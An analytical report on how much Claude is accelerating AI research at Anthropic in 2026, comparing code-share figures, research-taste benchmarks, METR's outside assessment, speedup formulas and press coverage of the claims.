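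The choice of tasks also matters, because a list drawn from July's records includes work that people took on only because Claude had made it quick, and Claude probably leads more of that work than of the rest. Claude's share of the work may also have grown more gradually than the rise since February suggests. If Claude went from doing slightly less than "most" of many tasks to slightly more, those tasks would all have moved into AL4 within a few months. Even so, these problems alone can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, unless the way Claude rated the tasks changed.

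Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish the measures regularly and let independent evaluators inside the company monitor them. That would help, though outsiders may still see little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

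### Why 80% of the code can mean 26% of the lead

Claude can write nearly all the code for a task that a person leads. For example, a hypothetical research team has 50 tasks that each need 100 lines of code. Claude leads 13 of the tasks and writes all the code for them. It collaborates with people on another 33 and writes 85% of the code for those. People do the remaining four without Claude.

| | Tasks | Lines by Claude | Lines in total |
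|---|---|---|---|
| Claude leads | 13 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Claude collaborates | 33 | 2,805 | 3,300 |
| People work without Claude | 4 | 0 | 400 |
| Total | 50 | 4,105 | 5,000 |

Claude leads 26% of the tasks, leads or collaborates on 92%, and writes 82% of the code. All three percentages are close to Anthropic's published figures.

Six months earlier, the same team might have led all 50 tasks itself, with Claude collaborating on 46 of them. If Claude wrote 85% of the lines in each of those 46, it would have written 3,910 lines, or 78% of the total. Over the six months, its share of the code would have risen by only four points, while the share of tasks it led rose from zero to a quarter. Once Claude writes most of the code, its share of the code depends little on who leads the work.

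The code share covers all the code Anthropic merges, including code for the apps and services it sells, while the index covers only work on models. Much of that work, such as reading results or deciding to stop an experiment, produces no merged code. The code share is from May and the index is from August, but this matters less because Claude's share of the code was probably at least as high by August.

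The quarter of the work that Claude leads also doesn't necessarily produce a quarter of the improvement in the models, since Claude probably leads the clearer and more routine tasks first. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found in its assessment that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

### Whether judgment is still the human part

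Favaro and Clark write that people still have an advantage in "research taste and judgment". The skills they list are picking problems worth working on, knowing which results to believe, and recognizing when an approach will lead nowhere.

Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions at first seems to support them, since people mostly decided what to do and Claude mostly decided how. A model read the record of each session and sorted the session into one of nine kinds of work. Anthropic then compared these labels with automatic records, such as whether the session had added or deleted any code. About 56% of the sessions were for writing, fixing or testing code, 17% for operating software, 14% for planning a change or exploring how a system works, and 13% for analyzing data or producing documents.

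The claim is about who makes better decisions, but these figures only show who makes them. A customer who wants a broken button fixed will choose that goal no matter how good the agent's judgment is. Most of the sessions were also ordinary software work. And people do much of their planning in meetings or in their heads, which Claude Code doesn't record, so the 14% figure probably far understates planning's share of the work.

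*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly tested one part of judgment, how well a model designs experiments and learns from the results once it is given a problem. To separate this from coding skill, the test divides the work between two agents. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back, and the Researcher then decides what to try next. The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip widely used to train AI.

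For comparison, 24 experts played the Researcher under the same limits. They had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

A model's compute multiplier is the amount of computing the expert needs to reach a score, divided by the amount the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, and its attempts cost about one-thirtieth as much as an expert's. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results differed greatly between the eight tasks, but even the low end is better than the best expert's result.

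This is a problem for the broad claim that judgment is still human. Deciding which experiment to run next is much of what researchers mean by taste, and the best model did it more efficiently than people who do it for a living. Unlike Anthropic's test of next steps, TasteVal carried out the suggestions, so nobody had to guess how they would have turned out.

The experts were still better at knowing which results to trust and when to give up on an idea, two of the three skills on Favaro and Clark's list. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people with the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another recent model, rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. It also rarely gave up on an idea partway through, usually canceling only when the code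 was faulty. It tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while people usually tested one change at a time.

The models also didn't come up with anything new. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 final submissions with the published literature, and it found no new components. A search of about 1,600 more experiments from the best attempts found none either. The experts' submissions contained nothing new either. About 72% of them combined known methods, 20% followed a standard recipe and 8% changed a known method. Forty hours of computing on a set problem probably wouldn't produce a new idea, so TasteVal can't show whether people are better at having them.

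Every TasteVal task came with a reliable score, which is rare in research. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and how it worked, so models had to find their own way to measure progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. But if a missing score hinders models more than people, both TasteVal and Anthropic's safety project overstate how well Claude would do research on most problems.

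TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, the first skill on the list. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) come closer to measuring it in *TASTE*. They showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which one experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time. The test treats the researchers' opinions as the right answers. Nobody carried out the proposals, and a model with better taste than the researchers would lose marks when it disagreed with them.

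Estimates of how long the human advantage will last depend on which trend is used. On TasteVal, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months and shows no sign of speeding up. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the results of experiments, a skill that helps researchers avoid running pointless ones. The models scored about halfway between a naive guess and the best that random variation allows. If the current trend continues, they won't close 90% of that gap until October 2030.

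People still do better at a narrower part of research judgment than Favaro and Clark's phrase suggests. They seem to be better at choosing problems and deciding what to believe, but they no longer have a clear lead in planning experiments on problems with a good scoring metric, which is a large part of the daily work.

### Following time and money

Months before Anthropic published any of these figures, others were looking for ways to measure how far AI had taken over AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop at CSET, a Georgetown University policy center, defines AI R&D automation as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D. By this definition, a high share of AI-written code is evidence of automation only if it speeds up research. Some observers expected full automation and others saw AI as one more software tool, but line counts would rise in either case.

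Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures in March 2026 because they thought benchmarks focused too much on software engineering and gave too little information about the effects of automation inside companies. They consider none of the measures sufficient alone, so each has to make up for weaknesses in others. Five cover things that counting lines of code leaves out.

| Measure | What it could show | How it could mislead |
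|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Which activities AI has taken over, and what now holds people up | More time spent checking could mean greater care or worse code |
| Share of R&D spending that goes to capital, such as computing, instead of staff | Whether machines are taking over work the company used to pay people for | The share also rises if the company simply trains bigger models |
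| How the company divides its computing power | What the research is for, such as safety or new abilities | Some kinds of research need little computing |
| Number of researchers | Whether the company needs fewer people | It may hire more people because each one gets more done |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI has begun to choose as well as carry out | A person may sign off on a choice that AI really made |

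Records of how engineers and researchers spend their time would be the most useful addition to the June figures. Kwa had to guess that engineers used to spend half their time coding, and records from before and after Claude Code would replace that guess with a measurement. They would also show whether researchers now spend the hours they save choosing problems, as Favaro and Clark's account implies, or checking Claude's work.

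Spending is harder to interpret. If a company spends $40 million on researchers and $60 million on computing, the capital share is 60%. If a year later it spends $50 million on researchers and $200 million on computing, the share is 80%. The increase could mean that the company is running thousands of AI agents that do work people used to do, or that it bought a larger cluster and trained a larger model while its researchers worked as before. To tell which, one would need to know how much of the computing power went to running agents.

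Companies may not want to publish such details, since rivals could learn from them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the measures confidentially and perhaps release only industry-wide totals. Outsiders can check computing power more easily than most things. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D.

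Anthropic published one such breakdown with its index in September. In a week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D went to safety work, according to 杨 in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*. The share was about 12% for the R&D that AI was driving. Safety research often needs less computing than training a frontier model, as IT之家 notes, so neither figure is a good guide to how much effort the company puts into safety. But the difference suggests that Anthropic was handing over safety research to Claude at least as readily as its other work on models.

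## How much faster AI itself advances

AI doesn't advance four times as fast when the people who build it work four times as fast, partly because their experiments are limited by computing power. Suppose a researcher spends two days preparing an experiment, which then runs for five days on a set of chips. If Claude cuts the preparation to half a day, the whole process takes 5.5 days instead of seven, so the researcher is only 1.27 times as fast. The researcher could use the saved time to prepare more experiments, but those have to wait if the company has no spare chips.

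Some AI progress also comes from training larger models for longer with existing methods. That takes money, chips and electricity, which faster researchers don't supply.

### From faster staff to faster progress

In its April post on Mythos Preview, Redwood Research combined both effects in a formula. If *L* is the serial labor acceleration and *C* is the factor by which computing power for experiments grows, research progresses *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45 times as fast. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed of research. Doubling only the speed of the staff makes research 1.46 times as fast.

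Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and one-third to extra computing power in training. If research speeds up by a factor of *R* while training runs grow at their usual pace, AI progress speeds up by a factor of (2/3 × *R*) + 1/3.

If Anthropic's staff really worked four times as fast, with no extra computing power for experiments, research would progress about 2.15 times as fast and AI about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood Research guesses that the staff work 1.55 times as fast, in which case AI would advance about 1.2 times as fast. To double the pace of AI progress, the staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

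The exponents are guesses, and Redwood Research also considers 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor. The labor exponent is low if chips are the main limit on research and high if people are.

| Serial labor acceleration | AI progress, labor exponent 0.3 | AI progress, labor exponent 0.55 | AI progress, labor exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood Research's guess) | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
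| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.21 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| 4 (the staff poll, taken literally) | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |
| 5.3 | 1.43 | 2.00 | 2.48 |

To double the speed of AI progress, staff would have to work 3.7 times as fast if the exponent is 0.7, or 21 times as fast if it is 0.3. In a similar model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the figure is about eight times, according to Redwood Research. The formula also describes the speed of progress at one moment and ignores diminishing returns, the tendency of discoveries to get harder once researchers have made the easy ones.

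Kwa's central estimate is that the eightfold rise in code corresponds to staff working 2.5 times as fast. The formula converts that into AI progress 1.44 times as fast.

Kwa himself gives 1.77 times, because he starts from his simple estimate of 2.83 instead of 2.5 and stops at the speed of research, without allowing for larger training runs. If he allowed for them, he would get about 1.5. For the same reason, he puts the staff speed needed for a doubling at about 3.5 times, while Redwood Research puts it at 5.3.

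### Anthropic's threshold for a doubling

Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a warning line in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version in force since July. Anthropic crosses the line if overall progress in capabilities runs twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, or if Anthropic expects this to happen. It must also be plausible that the speedup comes from AI automating the research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

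In the Mythos Preview system card in April, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would require uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". The median uplift in its staff poll was fourfold, so a doubling would require about 40-fold uplift.

Redwood Research objected that a 40-fold serial labor acceleration would far more than double the pace of AI progress. Its formula gives 5.4 times, though it trusts the formula only for increases below about 30-fold. A mere doubling would require an exponent on labor of about 0.25, which is below the lowest value Redwood Research considers plausible. Anthropic may have meant that the pace would double once the answers to its poll reached 40, which might not correspond to a real 40-fold acceleration because such polls mostly capture impressions. Redwood Research acknowledged this possibility and asked the company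 to publish its model or let outsiders review it.

Redwood Research disputed a second argument in the system card. Anthropic had reasoned that, even if AI had caused the recent jump in capabilities, older models were responsible, so the jump was no evidence about Mythos Preview. Redwood Research called this backward, because if weaker models had sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up more.

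Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research moved closer to a doubling over the summer. In its August Risk Report, the company wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had also become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer registered improvements.

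METR read a private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Readers of the public version could not have known that the company was so close to its own threshold.

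METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR had been more critical of the previous report, from February. In its May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence didn't support the conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low, although METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. Anthropic's evidence included a small staff survey with coarse answer options, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking that AI could substantially speed up AI R&D long before automating all of it.

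By early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reports.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, is the most direct outside evidence on the pace of progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic, who interviewed about 15 of its staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used free tokens (units of model use) from Anthropic, mostly to analyze data.

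*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data, which also includes benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR saw these scores, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but called this conclusion highly uncertain. It covers only "well-specified tasks", which have clear criteria for success.

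The main evidence that METR could publish is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that rate, Anthropic's models improve about as much in one year as they previously did in two, which does not mean they are twice as capable as a year ago.

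METR says it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it redacted most of the key evidence to withhold information that could help other AI developers go faster. That is believable, because training details are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. But the redactions leave outsiders to judge the conclusion largely by AECI, which METR itself says was not the best evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

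### Why accounts give different ranges

Accounts of the assessment give ranges of 1.1 to 2.9, 1.3 to 3, and 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny gives all three, and each describes something different.

| Estimate | Range | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 1.3 to 3 | METR's overall judgment. A figure near either end would not surprise it |
| 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 | Growth of AECI since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval |
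| – | 1.1 to 2.9 | The same growth under other choices of how to analyze the data |
| 1.4 | – | The result when METR includes models from all developers |

Mowshowitz labels the range from 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, but it is a judgment that also draws on evidence besides the index. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is statistical and assumes that METR's main method is right. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 drops that assumption, so it is the better guide to what the index alone can show, and its lower end would mean almost no acceleration.

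The accounts also use different baselines. Cotra compares the latest year with the twelve months before it, while Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz use the roughly 19 months from March 2024 to October 2025. An Associated Press story, published by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), compares the present pace with that of "a year ago". The 19-month period is the one to use because Bot Mutiny ties it directly to METR's main estimate.

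METR offers two explanations for why the figure of 1.4 is lower than 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do, in which case its own series would be the better measure. The first explanation would lower the estimate for Anthropic and the second would not, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell which is right.

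The estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when METR added unreleased models, Mowshowitz writes. He points out that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, suggested that Mythos Preview might simply be a larger model trained with more computing power, in which case later models could fall back toward the old trend. The later internal models did not fall back. According to Lorica, METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

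### What a doubling implies about the staff

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old pace. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling. On a stricter reading, AI would have to produce the whole doubling, and METR's central figures would fall slightly short of the threshold.

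Redwood Research's formula can convert these paces back into the speed of the staff.

| Pace of AI progress | Pace from AI alone, at 80% of the increase | Serial labor acceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.7 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.32 | 2.0 |
| 2 (METR's judgment) | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 9.3 |

Kwa's estimate of 2.5 fits a pace between 1.4 and 2. Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 is too low to match any row in the table, but it dates from April, and METR's period runs to October.

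Cotra gets a higher figure from similar assumptions. She reasons that research must run 2.5 to 3 times as fast for AI progress to double, because larger training runs contribute the rest. She widens this range to two to three times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. She treats labor and computing power as equally important to research, so staff must work four to nine times as fast, the square of the research speedup.

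Cotra then accounts for diminishing returns. Before AI helped much, Anthropic kept up a steady pace by hiring more people and buying more chips as discoveries got harder. At twice the pace, researchers use up the easy discoveries twice as fast. The company can't hire twice as fast, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months, staff might need to be about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report being about twelve times as fast.

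The twelvefold uplift is self-reported and has all the weaknesses of the earlier poll, but it is still useful for checking Anthropic's April estimate that doubling the pace of AI progress required roughly ten times the uplift it then observed. Staff reported a fourfold uplift in March and about a twelvefold uplift in the autumn, when METR found that the pace had roughly doubled. If the two reports are comparable, the doubling took about three times the March uplift, and Anthropic's threshold was much closer in April than the company thought.

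The line counts also allow a rough comparison over the whole period. For each quarter, the table applies Kwa's simple formula to Anthropic's code output, assuming staff spend half their time coding, and then applies Redwood Research's formula, assuming no extra computing power.

| Quarter | Code output (2024 = 1) | Speed of the staff | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
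| Q1 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Q2 2026 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Q3 2026 | 45 | 6.7 | 2.2 |

The average over the four quarters is about 1.6, which is lower than METR's estimate but well inside its range. Counting every line at face value makes the result too high, and leaving out any help with work other than coding makes it too low. The last row is the least reliable because Anthropic may have counted its engineers differently by then.

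The first row helps explain the gap. METR dates the acceleration from October 2025, but engineers were merging only 2.5 times as much code in late 2025, which could hardly have sped up AI progress much. METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably contributed at that stage.

Such causes have sped up progress before. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI linked to models that reason through a problem at length before they answer. A new method can therefore speed up progress even if people do all the research, so faster progress on a capability index doesn't show that AI caused it. The evidence that Anthropic redacted includes METR's reasons for crediting AI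 with 80%.

### Whether chips deserve some of the credit

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training runs, but Anthropic also needs computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that computing power for experiments could explain much of the speedup. If AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test. Each additional chip then becomes more useful, so their company has a strong incentive to give them more chips.

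Suppose Claude makes the staff 2.2 times as fast and Anthropic gives them 2.2 times as much computing power for experiments as it otherwise would have. Research then goes 2.2 times as fast under the formula, and AI progress goes 1.8 times as fast. Without the extra computing power, the staff would have to be 4.2 times as fast for the same result. Tadepalli's argument could therefore reconcile METR's estimate of the pace with fairly modest estimates of how much faster the staff work.

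It also changes how much of the acceleration is attributed to AI. Labor has an exponent of 0.55, so AI would account for 55% of the joint effect and chips for 45%. If the joint effect is 80% of the whole acceleration, which is METR's figure, AI's share of the whole is 44%. Tadepalli therefore puts AI's share below half.

This depends on Anthropic having expanded its experiments as much as its staff sped up. Chips are scarce, and the company also needs them for training and for serving customers, so its experiments may have grown by less. Only growth beyond the old rate counts, because the earlier pace of progress already included growth at that rate. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how much computing power it used for experiments each month.

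If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because Claude had made them worth buying, AI was still the original cause. But the threshold in Anthropic's policy separates AI automation from faster growth in computing power, so the company would have to decide how to count those chips.

### Measuring models that outgrow the tests

AECI depends on benchmarks, and a benchmark becomes uninformative once models solve nearly all of it. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, has a similar problem. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and measures each task's length by how long the people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In the original series, the time horizon doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes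 a report by MIT Technology Review.

In the June essay, Anthropic cites a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Mythos Preview, close to the limit of what METR could then measure. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, a model a year later would manage tasks that take a person 128 hours. To time such a task, METR would have to find someone with the right skills to work on it for more than three weeks. It would then need many more tasks of the same length, because one success or failure is weak evidence of a model's ability.

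In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. The researchers added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks they estimate would take people far longer than those in the original set. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

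In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been skeptical of AI forecasts, welcomed the more creative tests and said the results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

A likely cause is the way companies train their models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best where a computer can check success immediately, as in coding and mathematics. A good choice of research direction is much harder to reward because its results may take a year to appear.

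This limits what METR's twofold estimate means for self-improving AI. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which don't include research work such as designing a useful evaluation. If judgment is improving more slowly than performance on well-specified tasks, an index made of those tasks will overstate how quickly Claude is approaching being able to choose its own research.

### Whether a bottleneck lies ahead

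O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that AI shifts the bottleneck in research from programmers to data centers. Faster engineers can write scripts, set up tests and fix failures in hours instead of days, but they still need cluster time, electricity and clean data to find out whether an idea works. On this view, Anthropic's progress so far would be a poor guide to what comes next, because the company has been using up the gains that didn't depend on chips.

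METR looked for signs of this and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, Lorica reports. The finding is significant because METR saw Anthropic's internal data. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz, so outsiders can't check whether METR expects chips to matter less than O'Shei does or expects Anthropic to buy enough of them.

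The second possibility is realistic because computing power is growing quickly, by Kwa's estimate threefold a year. That growth alone would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year, before diminishing returns. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while staff became 3.5 times as fast, research would go about five times as fast. Kwa expects Anthropic's threshold to trigger when AI alone doubles the pace of research, and he is alarmed partly because this fivefold speedup could happen without AI ever doing that.

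Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between these. He argues that strong versions of the bottleneck view, which he has seen economists endorse, can't be right, because faster labor has already roughly doubled the pace. Chips could still become the main limit at higher speeds, which he always considered the most plausible version of the view. He adds that some better algorithms may work only in very large models, so researchers couldn't discover them without ever larger training runs.

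Davidson's argument against the strong view depends on METR's claim that AI assistance caused most of the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic avoided the bottleneck by adding chips, and the past year shows less about what faster staff could achieve without more chips. Redwood Research also warns that its formula may fail when labor and computing power get far out of proportion. The exponent of 0.55 might hold when staff work four times as fast but be much too optimistic when they work 40 times as fast.

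Diminishing returns could slow progress even if Anthropic had all the chips it wanted. According to Cotra, the uplift from AI has to keep growing for the pace to stay at twice the old rate, so the pace would fall back if Claude stopped improving. Claude has kept improving so far, and each better model adds to the labor that goes into the next one.

If chips become the limit, line counts won't show it. Engineers waiting for experiments to run can keep merging more code every quarter while AECI rises no faster than before.

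## How the press and commentators read the figures

Most people who saw the 80% and eightfold figures saw them in the news, not in Anthropic's essay. The comparison below covers twelve news stories and commentaries from June 2026.

### Twelve accounts of the essay

Three of the twelve gave neither code figure. Axios reported only that new company data suggested AI had sped up coding, debugging and research. CNN's *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself*, by Isidore, focused on Clark's remark that the AI industry has a gas pedal but no "brake pedal". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discussed the coding results without numbers in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*.

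The other nine reported the eightfold rise, but only three passed on Anthropic's warning that it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* put the warning under a subheading about how unclear the real gain was. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* was skeptical of the company on most points but gave it credit for the warning. State of Brand's *Anthropic's "AI Builds Itself" Story Lands Right on IPO Schedule* (2026) also gave it credit, but complained that the caveats sat "two scrolls down from the numbers built for sharing".

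The complaint is fair, because the essay opens with the eightfold figure and adds the caveat only much later. *Anthropic highlights danger of AI recursive self-improvement*, a Miami Herald story from the financial site TheStreet, left out the caveat, and so did Ghosh's *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (2026). Both used the 2021–2025 baseline, which appears only in the essay's opening, so the figure probably came from there.

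Four other articles gave both figures without the caveat: Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

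| Account | Main point of the headline | Code figure given first | Caveat on lines | What the writer took the evidence to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | AI may soon help build its successors | None | – | AI is starting to change how companies build AI |
| Isidore, CNN | AI will soon be able to improve itself | None | – | The industry needs a way to stop |
| Marcus | No need to panic | None | – | Faster coding under human control |
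| Nolan, Fortune | A warning and a call for a global pause | 80% | No | AI development at Anthropic has changed dramatically |
| Scientific American | A warning that critics doubt | 80% | No | A shrinking human role, according to Anthropic |
| The Next Web | Claude writes 80% of its own code | 80% | No | Large gains in productivity |
| The Decoder | Claude writes over 90% of the code | 90%, in the headline | Yes | Much more code, with an unclear gain |
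| Tom's Hardware | The warning has a hidden message | 80% | Yes | Fast progress that still depends on chips |
| State of Brand | The essay suits the share offering | Eightfold | Yes | A pitch to investors |
| Miami Herald | Self-improving AI is dangerous | Eightfold | No | Companies can already automate much of model-building |
| Ghosh | Claude wrote 80% of the code in Claude | 80% | No | Large gains in productivity |
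| Goldstein | Anthropic is sounding the alarm | Eightfold | No | Self-improving AI is approaching fast |

Scientific American gave its critics plenty of space but left out Anthropic's own admission, which would have helped their case.

TechRadar's *You would be able to say to it* appeared before Anthropic published the code figures and is about the Institute's research agenda of 7 May. It is easy to mistake for coverage of the essay because it quotes Clark on AI that builds a better version of itself.

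### Common misreadings

A post that circulated in the summer claimed Anthropic's president had revealed that 80% of the company's engineers had "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026), published on 2 August, traced the number to the June essay and found no source for the president's supposed statement. The 80% is a share of merged lines, and the share of engineers who use agents could be very different. For example, if two engineers in ten use agents to write 400 merged lines each, and the other eight type 25 each, agents write 80% of the code although only 20% of the engineers use them.

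The post also began with "BREAKING", although the figure was for May. By September the figure was further out of date, since Anthropic put Claude's share for that month at more than 90%.

Several headlines confused Anthropic's codebase with Claude itself. The Next Web said Claude writes 80% of "its own code", as did *Anthropic warns of AI losing human control*. Ghosh wrote of the code "used in Claude". In October, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026) used the same wording for the figure in the S-1. But the Claude model is a huge set of numbers, which a training program adjusts automatically as it works through data. The codebase includes that program, but also the apps and services Anthropic sells, so a line Claude writes for a billing page counts as much as one it writes for training. The misreading makes it sound as if Claude had already rebuilt most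 of itself.

In one test, Mythos Preview made a program for training a small AI model run 52 times as fast. In a related mistake, Goldstein took this as a speedup of Claude itself, writing that it could "run its operating code fifty-two times faster" than eleven months earlier.

The Next Web introduced the eightfold rise with the sentence "The productivity gains are stark". *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also described the June data as productivity gains. Anthropic had counted lines of code, and the estimates that convert those counts into working speed give a speedup of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times. An earlier MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East report on Amodei's October 2025 conversation with Benioff credited Claude with raising the productivity of Anthropic's teams roughly tenfold. The chart in the June essay shows that engineers in that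 quarter were merging only 2.5 times as many lines as in 2024.

The Decoder used 90% in its headline and 80% in its text. Both numbers come from the essay, where the 80% is the count of merged lines and the 90% is the leaders' broader estimate. Readers who followed the subject had already seen higher numbers, such as the "pretty much 100%" that Nolan (2026) quoted from Boris Cherny in January, and could easily have taken the June figure for a decline.

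Some accounts added a date that the essay does not give. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) said the essay warned of self-improving AI within two years, and Goldstein wrote that such AI was perhaps two years away. The essay's timeline labels that stage "20XX?". Clark's forecast for the end of 2028 comes from a separate interview.

### The pause that Anthropic didn't call for

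Many outlets reported that Anthropic wanted AI development to stop. According to Nolan's headline, the company was urging a global pause, though her article explained the conditions. The headline of HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* also said that Anthropic "Wants To Hit Pause". The Fudan commentary described the essay as an appeal to AI labs to slow down or pause.

In one case, the error came from the headline alone. The local station KEYT ran Isidore's (2026) CNN story under a headline about AI that improves itself. Another station, 6abc, ran nearly the same text under the headline *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*, which also announced a call for a "global freeze on development".

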